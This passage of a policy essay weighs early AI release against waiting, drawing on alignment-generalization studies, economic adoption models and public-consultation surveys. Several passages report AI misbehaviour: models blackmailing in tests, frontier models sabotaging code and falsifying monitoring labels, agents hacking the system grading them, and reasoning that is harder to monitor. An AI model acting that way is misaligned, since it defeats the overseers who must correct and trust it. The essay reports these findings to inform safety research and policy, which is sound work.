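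Quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, produced the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail.

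Training a model on cases close to a test can hide a problem from anyone who looks only at that test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases close to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate there was near zero. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These experiments mostly measure whether good behavior carries over from one situation to another in models of similar strength. Altman's argument depends on it carrying over from weaker models to stronger ones. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 but had no systematic evidence on how their methods would work as models grow more capable.

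In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this more directly by having AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used to develop them. That is encouraging, but the agents could measure their progress because public tests for these faults already existed, and nobody has a test for a fault that first appears in a stronger model.

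The same alignment training can also have different results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalized from it to different values. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means that they cannot tell from the examples of good behavior alone which values a model will learn.

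In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character, Lindsey added, often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many kinds of training before they found some that carried over well. Lindsey was giving a judgment rather than a measurement, but works with the models and has an employer that would prefer better news. Cases that Anthropic researchers presented in the summer of 2026 also support Lindsey's view. In them, frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI.

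Developers have monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but this method is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

People at the leading companies do not treat current models' good behavior as proof that alignment is solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Pachocki of OpenAI regards the generalization of values as the fundamental challenge of alignment, according to a paraphrase by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

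### When there is enough to learn from

If studying weak systems reveals little about strong ones, the timing of the low-stakes period matters as well as its length. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress but said a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment risks, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

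This is awkward for Altman's argument. Researchers can learn about deception and cyberattacks from current models because these models can deceive and attack, and those abilities raise the stakes. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is right, the stakes were already rising when the most instructive period began. Altman wrote that the stakes were relatively low in February 2023, but by Amodei's account there was little to learn about alignment then.

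The failure of chat-based safety training in Claude 4 supports Amodei's argument, since lessons from chatbots had not prepared Anthropic for agents. His argument is weaker when applied to society as a whole. He also wrote that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing", which was also true in 2023. Legislators could work out who should inspect AI companies and what companies should have to disclose without waiting for a model capable of cyberattacks.

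### Views formed about chatbots

Experience with chatbots can teach people what they want from chatbots. An office worker who saves an hour a day by using a chatbot for routine letters may want to keep using it, as long as someone checks the letters and customers can still reach a person. Even if millions of people agreed, they would not have settled what to do about AI that replaces most work. The worker welcomes the saved hour because the employer still pays for the whole day. If AI did the whole job, the worker would have to ask where people's income should come from and who should own the systems that produce it.

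People who lose their work early get a better preview. A translator who no longer gets commissions knows whether she misses the work itself or only the money. But she is looking for another job in an economy where most people still have one, and taxes on their wages help pay for her benefits. If AI replaced most work, she could not count on finding another job or on benefits funded this way. Her experience could show what people need when they lose a job to AI, but not how a society could provide it when most people have lost theirs.

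Chatbots are an even poorer guide to what people would owe an AI that had interests of its own. People ordinarily use a chatbot as a tool and judge it by how well it serves them. According to Mowshowitz, Pachocki expects that AI will not remain a tool. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o had lost something they valued, but their loss doesn't show whether the company could have wronged the model.

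Asking the chatbot would not settle this either, because developers can train how it talks about itself. Some of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used described the inner lives of AI characters who set healthy boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. In one test, a model trained on ethical advice reasoned that it should accept being shut down because the company had followed a legitimate process. This behavior is probably desirable, but it is poor evidence of whether the model has an interest in continuing to run. A public that formed its view from such conversations might have to reconsider it whenever a developer changed the training.

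### What is likely to last

Lessons about how to find and correct mistakes should last longer than lessons about a particular model. Suppose a school tells teachers to recognize AI-written essays by their invented quotations. That advice becomes useless once models stop inventing quotations. It would still be useful to require pupils to disclose their use of AI and to have a committee revise the rules every year.

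The same is true inside AI companies. The training that worked on Claude Sonnet 4 may fail on a much stronger model, but the researchers' habit of testing a remedy in situations unlike those used in training would still be worth keeping. So would disclosing faults. Because Anthropic had published the faults of its earlier models, outsiders could see that the incidents of 2026 had precedents and ask why the faults remained.

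Oversight works only while people can still correct the system, so practice in supervising weak systems will not be enough if a strong one can disable the supervision. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* gives the example of the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA could repair by sending it new software. In 1982 an update meant to help its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. An AI system could deliberately interfere with people's ability to correct it. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

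Institutions also take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, warns that once AI greatly accelerates progress, there will by default be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. It argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Society could do this work while AI is still too weak for people to learn much about superintelligence from it, because the work depends less on knowing how the strongest systems will behave.

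## When to learn by releasing and when to wait

Society can learn about the risks of AI by releasing it and watching what happens, or by holding it back while researchers study it. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), Altman said that the only way to address the risks appropriately is "to ship product and learn". Economists have modeled both approaches mathematically. Two of their models address much the same worry but lead to opposite advice, because they differ on whether people have to use AI to find out that it is harmful.

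### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of them cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models once they are in use, even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

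Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, so λ = 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. While nothing goes wrong, μ falls according to the equation

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The left side is the change in μ per year. If λ is high, μ falls quickly, because a disaster that usually comes early would probably have happened already. If μ is close to 0 or 1, it changes slowly, because people who are almost certain learn little from another quiet year.

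For example, suppose people start with a 20% probability of disaster, or odds of 0.25 (one to four). The equation implies that t quiet years multiply the odds by e^(−λt). With λ = 0.1, ten quiet years reduce them to about 0.092, a probability of about 8.4%.

The number of sectors using the technology does not appear in this equation, so people would learn just as fast if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

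To decide when a sector should switch, they compare the extra output with the risk of getting stuck. The qualities of the old and new technologies are Qₒ and Qₙ, and they grow at the rates gₒ and gₙ. A sector produces Qₒ with the old technology and αQₙ with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits it. After a disaster, the new technology does damage of hQₙ per year in that sector (the original paper writes δ for h). The probability that the sector cannot switch back is η, and society discounts the future at the rate ρ. If the damage would be at least as large as the output, the sector should switch when

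αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (h − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the output gained now. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster arrives and traps the sector, and the bracket is the resulting loss, which includes the permanent loss of the old technology's output and the damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of a yearly amount that grows forever at the rate g.

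As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's lead over the old one grows, so it becomes worth adopting in one sector after another, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% prior, λ = 0.05, a 50% chance of getting stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

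A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly. With these numbers, the condition above implies that 29% of sectors use the slower-improving technology after 30 years, but only 14% use the faster-improving one. The faster-improving technology will do more damage if it proves harmful, because the damage grows with its abilities. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so society loses little by starting late. This holds only if the damage would be large; in sectors where it would be smaller than the output, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

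These time spans are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% prior is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser harms. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the 4% discount rate, because otherwise its future benefits would be infinite. It therefore cannot describe the very fast growth that some people expect from AGI.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on the technology would delay adoption but could not correct the order. A regulator could correct it by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of a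 disaster has fallen far enough.

### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls the kind of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning". He asks what changes if harms appear only when people use AI.

His model has two periods. Society chooses how much to use AI in each, x₁ and then x₂, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Full use for one period brings a benefit b. AI is harmful with initial probability μ, and if it is, full use for one period also does damage d, which is larger than b. Second-period payoffs are multiplied by a discount factor δ. If AI is harmful, people notice during the first period with probability x₁, so they learn nothing unless they use it, and full use tells them for certain whether it is harmful.

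Suppose first that people can stop using AI, and that they adopt it fully at the start. On average they gain b − μd in the first period. If harm has shown by then, they stop and get nothing in the second period. Otherwise they know that AI is safe and gain b. The total value is

V = b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

With b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, full adoption is worth 0.2 in the first period and 0.72 in the second, for a total of 0.92. If people wait a period, they learn nothing, and adopting AI in the second period has a present value of only 0.18. The value rises linearly with adoption between these extremes, so full adoption is best.

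Full adoption can be worthwhile despite a loss in the first period, because people learn from it whether AI is safe. With μ = 0.3, the first period is worth −0.2, so nobody would adopt AI for that period alone. But there is a 70% chance that people will learn AI is safe, which adds 0.63 and brings the total to 0.43.

By setting V to zero, one can find the highest risk at which this still pays:

μ = (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

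In the example, the limit is about 39%. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 61%, but the draft's own payoffs give a plus sign. At a risk of 50%, which the 61% limit would allow, full adoption would be worth 1 − 2 + 0.45, or −0.55, so it can't be a good idea.

Now suppose that people can never reduce their use of AI below x₁. If harm shows, they are stuck with a loss of x₁(d − b) in the second period. If none shows, they expand to full use, but AI may still be harmful without anyone having noticed. The total value is

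V = x₁(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − x₁)(d − b) − μx₁ · x₁(d − b)]

Inside the square brackets are the second-period payoffs if AI is safe, if it is harmful but nobody has noticed, and if people have noticed but cannot stop. With the original numbers (μ = 0.2), this simplifies to

V = 0.18 + 0.74x₁ − 0.54x₁²

The best start is 0.74/1.08, or about 69% of full use, with a value of about 0.43. Full adoption is worth 0.38 and waiting 0.18. More use makes harm more likely to show, but it also leaves less of society free to act on the discovery. (The draft's printed formula gives 94% here, which again doesn't match its payoffs.)

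With μ = 0.3, even the best irreversible start would lose about 0.07 on average, whereas never adopting AI loses nothing. Gans argues that people who expect AI to do more harm than good may still want to begin adopting it to learn. In this example, irreversible adoption is worthwhile for such people only if they put the risk between 25% and about 28.5%. If they can undo the release, the upper limit rises to 39%.

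### What decides between the two

We can also use Gans's model to test the value of a laboratory. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of discovering harm in the first period, however much AI the public uses. With the original numbers, the best choices are as follows.

| How people discover harm | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt fully (0.92) | Start at 69% (0.43) |
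| In a laboratory, half the time | Adopt fully (0.65) | Wait one period (0.45) |

Waiting is best only if people can learn about AI's harms without using it and cannot undo its adoption. Even then, immediate full adoption would be better than waiting for laboratory results if the laboratory had less than a 37% chance of finding the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, likewise argues that the case for pausing AI depends on what people can learn during the pause.

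Whether to release early or wait therefore depends on the AI system. Anthropic discovered Claude Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Both facts favor waiting before publishing the weights of such a model. A tutoring chatbot on a company's servers is a better candidate for early release. The company can withdraw it, and laboratory tests can measure its direct effect on a student but not how teachers, students and exams will change in response to one another. Gans gives education as an example of this difficulty. AI may make assessment harder and discourage students, but over time it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn.

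The hardest cases are harms that people can discover only through use and cannot undo, such as a generation of pupils who never learn to write well. In Gans's model, the best response to a moderate risk of this kind is partial adoption at first. A country could let some schools use chatbots for several years while others continued without them. Comparing the two groups would show what had changed, and teachers in the second group would still know how to teach without AI.

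In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary from June 2024, Gans recommends small experiments while damage can still be limited, along with reforms that make AI adoption easier to reverse. For instance, a hospital could keep staff trained to work without its AI system, so that they can still do the work if the system is switched off.

The case for release also depends on how reliably use reveals harm. If full use exposed a harmful AI only half the time, reversible adoption at a risk of 30% would be worth 0.025 instead of 0.43. Gans writes in the abstract of the 2025 journal version that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration of AI adoption". Someone who agrees should also want good records and independent researchers to examine them, because wide use may otherwise reveal very little.

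### Trials with a limited number of users

A society can gain experience with an AI system without releasing it to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer who can test a system on a limited group in the first period and then decide whether to release it widely. A larger group is more likely to reveal a harm, but the first testers add the most to that chance. For example, if 10,000 testers would settle whether the system is harmful, 100 testers might have a 10% chance of doing so, and 2,500 a 50% chance.

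Left to themselves, developers skip trials that society would want. Suppose a country has a million people, and each user of a product gains $100 from it but imposes a cost of a fiftieth of a cent on every person in the country, perhaps because the product makes fraud slightly easier. The total harm per user is $200, twice the benefit. But the developer can charge each user up to $100 and bears only its own fiftieth of a cent per user, so it has no reason to hold back. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, which makes them even less cautious.

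In this model, developers run private trials too rarely, but use too many testers when they do. They overlook most of the harm a trial does to other people, and their optimism leads them to expect more profit from a later release. These results may not hold for every real product, because the model leaves out the fixed costs of running a trial, which could discourage developers from testing at all.

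Making developers pay for the harm they cause would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. An upfront tax could correct for the developer's optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic it was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulation in two stages. The regulator first permits either a full release or only a trial. It then uses what the trial reveals to approve the product or order its withdrawal. The regulator needs a reasonable estimate of the harm, but it doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

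They write that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that companies would deliberately restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as exactly the kind of trial they had modeled. The project shows that a company may hold back a product voluntarily, but Anthropic restricted the release mainly to prevent misuse and give defenders a head start, and it excluded ordinary users.

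*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a situation closer to Glasswing, in which an AI company can release a new model to everyone or give it to defenders first, leaving attackers one generation behind. Successive public releases, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, raise the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but hardly change the defenders' welfare. Their welfare depends on how far ahead of the attackers they are, so a limited period of exclusive access can be better than immediate public release. This benefit comes from the head start and would exist even if the company learned nothing new about the model.

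Small trials also miss harms that appear only when a technology is widespread. A chatbot that slightly shifts its users' political views may have no visible effect on a town but change the result of a national election. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for cases where only release to the whole population is certain to reveal the harm. In such a case, a trial on 1% of the population might have only a 10% chance of revealing it.

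If release is irreversible, they advise a regulator to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. They represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so later information has no value and there is no reason for Gans's partial start. Gans's treatment seems more realistic for a technology that spreads over time, because even if early users can't give it up, others can still decide not to adopt it.

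### A limit that moves with the evidence

People can learn about AI by using it and by waiting at the same time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Some information comes from operating at a larger scale, and some comes only with time, such as evidence of a side effect that takes years to appear.

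The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up, based on what the regulator has learned so far. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes. The cap rises faster if the evidence is reassuring and can stay where it is if the evidence is worrying. This rule gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants.

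In this model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may ignore some harm to others or gain more than society does if the technology succeeds. It is therefore never more cautious than society would be with the same information. If it stays below the cap, it may have seen something worrying or want to keep its options open, and society benefits from its restraint. In practice, a company might also hold back a product to avoid competing with its own older ones, and society might then prefer it to move faster.

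Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon this rule later, which matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in has little reason to respect a limit. They add that their result still holds if a dangerous technology becomes safer over time, for example through better laws or safety research. In that case, waiting has value even if people learn nothing new about the risks.

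Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a similar choice for a firm that can deploy an AI system, try it in a small pilot or wait. Fast progress makes full deployment less attractive, because the system may soon be obsolete, but it can make a pilot more valuable. A society that expects much better models next year could likewise experiment widely while putting off choices it can't reverse.

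### What the models leave out

The economic models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans treat AI as one technology that either is or is not harmful. In them, a year without a disaster from today's AI system is evidence about next year's, although a more capable system may fail in new ways. If each new system brings a risk that its predecessors did not have, people have to start learning again, and a long record without a disaster is less reassuring than the equations imply.

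A more important omission for Altman's argument is that people may not yet know what they want. In these models, benefit and damage have fixed values, and people are uncertain only about whether harm will occur or how much. Altman hoped that people would also discover their aims, as the parents in the earlier example did when they came to want an essay-writing chatbot that gives hints instead of answers. Such discoveries would be an extra benefit of release, even if the chatbot was known to be safe. But people may also disagree about what counts as a benefit. One parent may value the hours a chatbot saves, while another thinks the purpose of homework is to spend those hours struggling with it. The equations then have no single b or d.

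The models also lack rival developers. Acemoglu and Lensman, and separately Gans, first work out what a single planner should do, and Guerreiro and colleagues include only one developer. But if one company waits while its competitors release similar systems, society still bears most of the risk. The cautious company can learn from its competitors' mistakes, but it may lose customers and influence to the least cautious of them. Advice to wait is therefore much more useful to a regulator who can make every developer wait than to a single company.

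The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can wait decades for evidence, but a government may lose its chance to decide if a rival catches up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), examines a regulator who promises to keep the risk of losing control of AI below about 1% a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Gan's scenario draws on judgments by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, if development went at full speed, its most dangerous stage would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe.

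To keep both promises, safety research would have to cut the risk from the final model by a factor of about 57, or almost six halvings. If the company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months. But nobody has measured how much such research reduces risk. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

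Gan finds that a company could start with safety research alone and then follow its original development schedule about a year late. Its computing power would have quadrupled by then, so the same development work would need only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research could continue alongside. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 8%. However, customers would receive no AI services for the first two years. Researchers would learn a great deal in that time, but the public would not be using new models, which is how Altman expects it to learn what it wants.

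## Whether people come to agree on what they want from AI

People who have used AI for years may know better what they want from it and still want different things. Altman's argument works only if their experience leads them to agree, and how likely that is depends on how much they have to agree about.

### What people might agree on

The most demanding kind of agreement is agreement on values, which means that people want the same things from AI for the same reasons. Large societies rarely reach such agreement on any subject.

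People can also agree on limits for different reasons. Suppose a country debates whether a chatbot may act as the romantic partner of a 15-year-old. A priest objects because he thinks courtship should lead to marriage, and a psychologist because she thinks teenagers need to learn to cope with rejection. They disagree about most other questions of love and sex, but both support a ban. The philosopher John Rawls called this sort of agreement an overlapping consensus when it concerns the basic principles of a society. Jacques Maritain, another philosopher, recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights in the 1940s "on condition that no one asks us why".

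People who cannot agree on limits may still agree on how to set them. The priest and the psychologist may want different rules about chatbot partners for adults, but each may accept a vote in parliament. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global citizens' assembly that would decide how fast the most capable AI may advance. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

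The wide bounds in Altman's 2023 essay would be an agreement on limits. Within those limits, OpenAI expected to give its products fairly restrictive default settings that users could easily change. Ball (2026) takes a similar view in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a personal post on an OpenAI blog. Ball thinks a small category of serious risks requires collective action, which should be "as narrow and modest as possible".

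Wide bounds leave people with fewer questions to settle together. A novelist can have a chatbot write violent scenes, and a parent can block such scenes. But some uses of AI affect people who did not choose them. If a campaigner has an AI write a different political message for each voter in town, the voters receive those messages whatever settings they prefer for their own chatbots. Someone has to decide whether the bounds allow this, and people with different views on free speech will disagree about the answer.

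### Experiments with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to write principles for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that the training method could not meet, which left 275 statements.

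An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers wanted statements that both groups supported, so they gave each statement this score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 72% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.285. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles. A statement could reach the resulting cutoff of 0.723 only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

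The participants agreed on a lot. The median score was 0.70, and most votes were lopsided. But the final list shows more agreement than the participants had, because the method left out whatever divided them.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

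Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to weigh conflicting principles and left this to the model. Under the public's list, the model should choose the friendliest response and also the most objective one. These may be different responses when, for example, a bad singer asks whether to audition.

The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic continued to write the principles for its products. However, it took one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, when it released Claude 3 in 2024.

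OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to judge examples instead of writing principles. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

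People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures how well people's choices fit OpenAI's rules as an OpenAI model interpreted them, not how much people agreed with one another. OpenAI noted that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules and may have raised the figure.

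OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the results. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, describes some of their decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted to allow more content tailored to particular groups or individuals, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed this until it had better safeguards.

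OpenAI had some reason not to treat these preferences as final, because participants had judged each answer in isolation. They had not, for example, weighed erotica against children's safety. But OpenAI did not later ask them to do so, or check its final proposals with them.

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind people's rankings, using criteria that participants in the original survey had written and rated from −10 to 10. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the facts without moral commentary, and others wanted the answer to point out the drawbacks for women. The researchers published all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per request. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the participants'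 dominant views.

The researchers tested the criteria by scoring new answers and having 982 people rank them. In comparisons of two answers, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. A group is easier to predict than its members partly because averaging cancels out many of their disagreements. The answers were also quite similar, since all of them were popular answers or rewrites of them, which may have made individual preferences unusually hard to predict.

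People may change their minds when they hear other views. *People Shaping AI*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum in November 2025 at which 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. They received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the project. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They became more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Cautious and enthusiastic people can agree on a limit like this one.

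Discussions like this take time, and most people cannot join many of them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. The agents reliably moved policies toward the preferences of the people they represented. However, agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence, so this method could favor people who know how to instruct an agent. In a study with 746 participants, people preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

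### Who kept the final decision

OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the public but did not give it the power to decide. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution with feedback from outside experts and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* calls the constitution a "living document", but Anthropic, rather than the public, decides how to revise it.

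Consultation can still have an effect. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Participants in one discussion talked about how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests when the tool was part of its decision process, although the pause may have helped as much as the reminder. However, Anthropic decided which groups to invite and what to do with their suggestions.

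*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, argues that the more thorough a company's constitution for its AI is, the more it seems to settle questions that should remain open to public debate. Whether AI should identify bombing targets, for instance, is a question for legislatures and treaties. A company cannot leave everything to legislatures, because a chatbot has to respond somehow to every request. But this only justifies the company in making a temporary choice, and doesn't mean the public has agreed to it.

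Publishing the rules at least gives critics something definite to dispute. OpenAI reports that its staff often reached real consensus once they wrote down the trade-offs precisely. The same method might help the public, but OpenAI's staff share an employer and have to ship a product, which some members of the public would prefer nobody shipped. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, sees a "yawning gap" in beliefs and priorities between everyone else and an elite that includes AI companies, academics and online commentators. If Dai is right, agreement inside a company is a poor guide to what the public would accept.

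### Whether experience brings opinion together

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. Over the next two years, the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled, to about a third, but overall concern hardly changed and stood at 50% in 2025.

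The parties did move closer together. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats in 2021, but by 2025 about half of each group was more concerned than excited. But in another Pew survey in 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats may have been thinking of the Republican administration then in office, in which case these figures could reverse after an election.

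Differences between countries were larger. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. A global rule on how fast AI may advance would need support from both populations, but each country could set its own rules on what chatbots may say to children.

The best evidence on how views differ by amount of AI use is a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov conducted for Anthropic in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. The daily users were also less likely to fear that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves (46% versus 62%).

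If using AI caused these differences, people should become less worried as use spreads, but the Pew figures show no such trend. The differences may instead exist because people who already liked technology started using AI first. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in private life, and nearly two-thirds of them called themselves early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the general public. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they began using AI. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey and treats the first one as a baseline.

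Fear is also an imperfect measure of what people have learned. About a fifth of those who worried about becoming dependent on AI said that losing access to it would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Some people may have stopped worrying because they had found AI useful and harmless, and others because they had grown used to relying on it.

Views on regulation hardly varied with how much people used AI. Among the heaviest users, 74% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. Their preferences in specific areas were also nearly the same as everyone else's, although they were much less likely to want to slow or stop AI development. Demand for regulation is therefore unlikely to disappear as people gain experience with AI.

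### Agreement on slogans and on trade-offs

In Anthropic's survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supported government involvement, but respondents agreed less about what the government should do. Of the eight areas listed, privacy and child safety were the only two where a majority wanted the government to have more than a minimal role.

The results on safety are similar. When asked to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, 44% of respondents included putting safety ahead of growth, but only 27% included slowing AI development for the sake of safety. Yet slowing down is one of the main things a company might have to do to put safety first. Respondents could choose only three measures, so those who left out slowing down did not necessarily oppose it.

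In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of the voters in a new poll thought AI was moving too fast. The pollsters had asked a different question, so this does not show that support for slowing down had nearly doubled. Someone can say that AI is moving too fast without considering the downsides of a slowdown. In Anthropic's survey, the most common hope for AI was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% of Americans put in their top three. A slowdown might delay those cures, so pollsters would learn more by asking how long people would be willing to wait for them.

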